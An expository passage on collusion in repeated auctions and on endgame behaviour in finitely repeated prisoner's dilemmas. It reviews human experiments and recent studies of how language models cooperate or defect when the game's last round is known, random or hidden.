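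In theory, a known last auction would break up any ring that relies on first-price auctions. But a city will keep needing road repairs, so it can't credibly announce a last auction. It could put ten years of work into one contract, leaving no later auction to share, but then only the largest firms might be able to bid.

A more practical choice is when to hold the auctions. Suppose two cities each buy road repairs from the same two firms, and each firm has agreed to leave one city to the other. If both cities hold their auctions on the same day, a firm that cheats can win both contracts, and its rival can't retaliate until they expire. If the cities take turns, the rival can retaliate at the next auction, halfway through the contract the cheater won. Staggered auctions therefore make collusion easier, contrary to what the judge in the AT&T case assumed, though the judge was right that long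 contracts make it harder.

Changing the schedule has a limited effect. Suppose the firms' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cities hold first-price auctions and will pay up to 1, and the interest rate is 5% a year. Under the formulas of Iossa and colleagues, contracts have to last longer than about 3.7 years to break up the ring if the auctions are staggered, and about 3.2 years if they are simultaneous. Longer contracts also leave a city stuck with a poor supplier for longer. Iossa, Rey and Waterson (2019), in *Organizing Competition for the Market*, find that staggered auctions bring more competitive pressure when several firms remain active. A buyer who synchronizes auctions to prevent a ring may therefore pay more if there is no ring.

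The seller can also publish less. If she hides the losing bids, a firm has more trouble signaling that it held back on purpose. Hiding the winning bid would also block the version of Aoyagi's scheme in which firms report through their bids. In procurement, private buyers can hide the winning bid, but public buyers often have to disclose the price they paid.

A reserve price limits the seller's loss even if the ring survives. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller without a reserve price earns 0.33 on average from competing bidders and almost nothing from a ring. With a reserve of 0.5, she earns 0.42 from competing bidders and 0.375 from a ring. But a quarter of the objects then go unsold, even though both bidders place some value on them. If she is certain she faces a ring, the best reserve is about 0.58, and a third of the objects go unsold.

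An even stricter reserve may break up the ring by leaving its members too little to share. Iossa and colleagues find that this is worthwhile for a buyer only if the firms are not too patient. If they are very patient, the necessary reserve would prevent so many purchases that the buyer does better to tolerate the ring. Two independent buyers may fail to stop a ring that a single buyer would stop, because each would rather have the other set the stricter reserve.

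A seller who changes the reserve price over time may do better. Larionov (2023), in *Full surplus extraction from colluding bidders*, constructs an equilibrium in which a very patient seller takes nearly all the surplus from colluding bidders without committing to future reserve prices. The result assumes that bids are public and that each bidder's value can be only one of two amounts, and the game has other equilibria.

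Surprisingly, a buyer can weaken collusion by setting a minimum bid. Chassang and Ortner (2019), in *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, point out that the minimum protects cheaters from the price war meant to punish them. Suppose two firms can do a job at no cost, take turns winning at a price of 1, and would compete the price down to zero after any cheating. To sustain this arrangement, they need a discount factor of at least 0.62, as before. If the buyer forbids bids below 0.2, each firm would still average 0.1 per contract in a price war, and the required discount factor rises to 0.67. A ring whose members have a discount factor of 0.65 would collapse, and the price would fall from 1 to 0.2. Chassang and Ortner find evidence in Japanese procurement data that minimum prices weakened collusion. But if the firms were already competing, the rule would raise the price from zero to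 0.2.

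## What people and language models do when they know the last round

Experiments can show how knowing the last round affects play, which the history of bidding rings could not, because the researcher chooses the last round and decides what the players know about it. The usual test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where backward induction predicts defection in every round if the players know which round is last.

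### Axelrod's two tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the fishing crews' game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used the same payoffs to test language models.

Axelrod announced that every game in the first tournament would last exactly 200 moves. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. None of the eight highest-scoring programs was the first to defect before the last few moves.

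A program that knows a game will last 200 moves can gain by defecting on the last one. To prevent this in his second tournament, Axelrod gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last. About half of all games would last more than 200 moves, but no program could tell which move was final. Tit-for-tat won again, among 62 entries.

The tournaments don't isolate the effect of the new rule, because entrants to the second had read Axelrod's analysis of the first and submitted different programs. They also had to fix a complete strategy in advance, whereas people in a laboratory can learn from one game to the next.

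### Cooperation that stops near the end

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyzes five earlier experiments with 340 participants and adds a new one. In all six, participants played the whole repeated game several times and changed partners between games.

People who know which round is last often start by cooperating and stop shortly before the end. In an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006), 74 participants played 20 games of ten rounds each. In the first game, 61% cooperated in round one and 22% in round ten. In the last game, the figures were 93% and 7%.

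The fishing crews' payoffs show why it can make sense to stay honest until late in the game. Suppose a crew's partner will be honest until some evening near the end, or until the crew lies to it, and will lie from then on. If the crew starts lying one evening before the partner had planned to, it earns 5 + 1 = 6 over the two evenings instead of 3 + 0 = 3. If it starts three evenings before, it earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 over the four evenings, but staying honest would have earned it 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9. A crew that doesn't know when its partner will start lying therefore risks more by lying much too early than by lying slightly too late.

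### How experience moves the breakdown

In an experiment Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, participants played 25 games of ten rounds. In almost 96% of play in the last five games, both players cooperated until somebody defected, and both defected from then on. Only 18% of play in the first five games followed this pattern. On average, players intended to defect first in round 9.2 in game 13 and in round 7.4 in game 25. Embrey and colleagues caution that Selten and Stoecker inferred some of these intentions from written comments, and that the set of players they counted changed from game to game.

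Andreoni and Miller (1993) seemed to find the opposite. Their 14 participants also played ten-round games, but the average first defection moved later, from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the twentieth.

Embrey and colleagues reconcile the two results by separating two kinds of learning. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most adopt a threshold strategy, which means cooperating until the partner defects or a chosen round arrives, then defecting for good. In the earlier experiments with eight or ten rounds, less than half of play fit such a strategy in the first game. By the last game, more than three quarters did in every experiment but one, where participants played only two games. As people learn this strategy, stray early defections disappear, so the average first defection comes later.

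Meanwhile, the best reply to a partner who will defect from round 8 onward is to defect from round 7. People who have settled on threshold strategies slowly learn this, and cooperation starts to break down earlier. Whether cooperation appears to rise or fall with experience depends on how far each kind of learning has gone when the experiment stops.

### Four rounds or eight

In their own experiment, Embrey and colleagues had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games each. Each game lasted four or eight rounds. Joint cooperation paid 51 points and joint defection 39. A lone defector got 87 points and the partner 5 in a difficult version, and 63 and 22 in an easy version.

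To compare these versions, Embrey and colleagues calculate how much trust cooperation requires. Suppose a player thinks that the partner either always defects or plays grim trigger, and chooses between the same two strategies. For the fishing crews over H evenings, grim trigger earns 3H against itself and H − 1 against constant lying. Constant lying earns H + 4 and H. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good if the chance that the partner plays it is at least

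1/(2H − 3).

This is 20% for four evenings and about 6% for ten. A longer game adds evenings of joint honesty, but the crew can still lose at most one evening to a partner who lies from the start.

The table gives the same threshold for the students' games, with the share who cooperated in the first and last rounds.

| Version | Trust needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
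|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

Trust seems to matter more to cooperation in long games than the number of steps of reasoning. The difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game require the same trust, but the eight-round game requires twice as many steps. If people cooperate because they can't reason backward through so many rounds, as is commonly thought, they should cooperate more in the eight-round game. The difference in first-round cooperation was not statistically significant, although the gap of 57% to 45% in the later games suggests that difficulty reasoning backward may still be part of the reason.

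In the easy eight-round game, the round where cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant's choices and used it to simulate further games. In the simulations, cooperation quickly fell below 10% in the other three versions. In the easy eight-round version, it was still falling very slowly after 1,000 games, and first-round cooperation could stay above 80% for a long time.

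Mao and colleagues (2017) came closest to running such a test with people. Their 94 participants played up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier as they played more games, but cooperation mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. About 40% of the participants never defected first, although this significantly reduced their earnings. They resemble the stubborn crew in the reputation model, though the crews in that model needed only a 1% chance of meeting one.

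### Strategy, kindness and reputation

The drop in cooperation in the last round has two possible explanations. People may cooperate only to keep their partner cooperating, or they may like to return cooperation but expect the partner to stop. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens (2012) separated these motives in a game with a random end, in which one player moved after seeing the other's choice. Players stated what they would do if the current round was the last and if it was not, in each case for every choice the other player might make. Pessimism about the partner therefore could not explain a difference between the two cases.

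The most common motive was strategic. People with this motive returned cooperation if the game was going to continue and defected if it was not. The share of the endgame effect they caused depended on how profitable cooperation was.

Other experiments tested the reputation model directly. Andreoni and Miller sometimes paired participants with a computer that played tit-for-tat. Cooperation was highest when the chance of meeting the computer was 50%, as the model predicts. Cox and colleagues (2015) showed one player how the partner had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have reduced cooperation by removing doubt about the partner's type, but cooperation rose.

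Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams of two play each other and recorded their discussions. Teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and then defect one round earlier, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing. They used about one layer of belief about the other side's reasoning, while backward induction over ten rounds requires nine.

### Random and uncertain endings

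Pedro Dal Bó (2005) compared games of known length with games that had a random end and the same average length. In one version, each player got 65 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected, while a lone defector got 100 and the partner got 10. When people knew the game would last four rounds, they cooperated 21% of the time. When there was a ¾ chance of another round after each one, which also gives four rounds on average, they cooperated 38% of the time. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports these results beside its own from language models.

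Normann and Wallace found no significant difference in average cooperation between games with a known end, an unknown end and two kinds of random end, though the type of ending did affect how cooperation changed over time. Their participants played only one repeated game each, so they had no chance to learn from an earlier ending. The result fits the other experiments, in which beginners don't yet play as if they had thought about the last round.

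In the experiment by Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, the two players received messages about the game's length that differed by five rounds, and many players cooperated beyond the round in their own message. This can be sensible. A player who read "15" and is still playing in round 16 can work out that the game will end after round 20. But the partner, who read "20", still has to allow for 25 and so has a reason to keep cooperating for now, as in Salmi's model of private departure dates.

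### Language models told that there are ten rounds

Many companies now use language models as agents that negotiate and trade, and researchers have begun to test them in the same games. The theoretical prediction for a known last round also applies to groups whose members keep changing partners. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of language-model agents that gossip about one another, considers a game in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to help another player. It proves that if everyone knows which round is last, self-interested donors never help in subgame-perfect equilibrium, even when everyone's past behavior is public.

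In April 2026, Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reported tests of 25 models from seven developers. Each prompt stated the payoffs, the history of play and the total number of rounds, which was ten in most games. The figures for each round combine several prisoner's dilemmas with other games in which players can cooperate. Three patterns stood out:

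- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99% to 100% of the time in round one and still did so 56% and 57% of the time in round ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 59% in round ten.
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine and then fell to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero in round ten.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round.

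In the earlier experiments with eight or ten rounds, 14% to 37% of people cooperated in the last round of their first game. People's first games are a better comparison for the models than games played after many others, because the models started each game with no experience of previous ones.

The decline in Claude's cooperation may not be an endgame effect. The Claude Opus and Sonnet models played only against fixed programs, some of which always defected or chose at random. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. Cooperation had therefore probably ended in many games well before round ten. The model's last-round cooperation rate may have been much higher than 57% against opponents that were still cooperating.

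Affonso compares Gemini's behavior to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, but a simpler explanation also fits. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also played against fixed programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In a ten-round game with the crews' payoffs, the best reply to either of these programs is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Constant cooperation earns 30, and constant defection earns 14. A player that expects such a partner therefore has no reason to defect before round ten.

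These results are imprecise for individual models. The nine most advanced ones, including all the Claude Opus models, played each game only once against each program.

### Changing the ending

GPT-5 Nano's constant defection could come from backward induction or from treating each round as a separate game in which defection is dominant. Researchers can tell these apart only by changing how the game ends and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

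In June 2025, Zheng and colleagues repeated Dal Bó's design with GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The table gives the share of cooperative choices.

| Ending | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10% | 16% |
| No chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| Exactly two rounds | 10% | 21% |
| ½ chance of another round | 27% | 38% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21% | 24% |
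| ¾ chance of another round | 38% | 38% |

A game with no chance of another round is a one-round game, and people treated the two descriptions alike. The language models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5% of the time when the game was described as having one round, and every time when the prompt mentioned a zero chance of another. Such a model seems to respond more to the mention of future rounds than to their probability. Raising the chance of another round from ½ to ¾ made people cooperate more but hardly changed the models' average cooperation rate.

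OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated at most 9% of the time under any ending condition. Backward induction from a known last round can't fully explain this, since they also defected when the end was unknown. Constant defection is still an equilibrium of an open-ended game, so defecting there was not a mistake.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied only the chance that the game would end after each round, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They stated this chance in the prompt. Each tournament began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten familiar strategies and two language models.

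| Chance of stopping after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least ½. Below that, Gemini's cooperation collapsed, as theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more. After each phase of a tournament, successful players gained copies at the expense of others. When the chance of stopping was 75%, Gemini grew from two copies to 16, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but the difference between 2% and 96% cooperation is too large to be due to chance.

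In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) distinguished how models respond to the type of ending from how they respond to the last round itself. The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Four players each received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so it cost its giver 0.6 but raised the group's total by 0.6.

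People in this game start by giving about half their tokens, then give about 0.9 tokens less each round over ten rounds. The models' average contributions rose slightly instead. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described a chance of continuing than when it stated a fixed length. But when the prompt announced the last round, which is the most important fact in a game with a known end, that model kept giving its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings Teo tried.

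Teo suggests that only larger models change their behavior in the last round, which would explain why Gemini 3 Pro did. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 often kept cooperating in round ten.

### A hidden end judged as a known one

Researchers can also misinterpret a test by applying the wrong prediction. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct this error in an earlier version of the paper. Seven models played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The earlier version described the length of the games as random with a known upper limit and treated cooperation as a departure from backward induction.

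If the models had known an upper limit, that prediction would have been right, for the same reason that honesty between the crews unravels from October 31. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts gave the current round number and no information about the length, so the models had no last round to reason back from. Conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium if a player thinks the game is likely enough to continue, so cooperating in round 15 was not an error.

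A limit on answer length also distorted the data. Some models reached the limit before giving a choice, and the software recorded their empty answers as defection. This affected 1,498 of the 1,920 choices by Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The recorded cooperation rate fell to 76%, which could easily be mistaken for the start of unraveling. Among valid answers, cooperation was about 95% in the first two rounds and still 90% in rounds 11 to 15.

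Pechon-Elkins and Chun now report the cooperation without comparing it to any equilibrium. That seems right, since nobody knows how long the models expected the game to last. Their correction also matters for other studies, because a model that stops answering in long games would appear to be using backward induction.

### What choices reveal about reasoning

A model may cooperate in an announced last round because it values its partner's payoff, follows a habit from training, or overlooks that the round is the last. Affonso points out that Claude's written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, which favors the first explanation, but concedes that Claude may not be inclined to apply backward induction. Gemini's written reasoning refers to trust and reputation until round nine and to defection in round ten.

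Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 such explanations and argue that the reasoning in them shapes the models' choices, because the models behave differently when they refer to the time horizon. This is suggestive, but a model could also produce both a choice and a fitting explanation from the same learned association. Gemini could also have recalled the right answer at a 75% chance of stopping instead of working it out, since textbooks recommend defection in a prisoner's dilemma that is likely to end at once.

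Experimenters could test whether a model reasons backward from the last round by changing one feature of the ending at a time. If it does, moving the announced end from round ten to round twenty should make it defect later, and replacing the announced end with a constant chance of stopping should remove the endgame effect. Describing the same ending in different words should change nothing. Singh and colleagues used both a known end after 50 rounds and a 5% chance of stopping, but they don't report the results separately, so their experiment can't show whether models reason backward.

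The wording of the rules can change how often a model bluffs, so its effect needs to be checked separately. In a bluffing game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested, GPT-4o-mini bluffed with low-value hands 8% of the time under one description of the rules and about 65% under two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 58% of the time under all three.

Results for one model may not hold for its successor. In Affonso's tests, average cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. None of these studies includes a model released after April 2026, so they are a poor guide to how the newest models would play a known last round.
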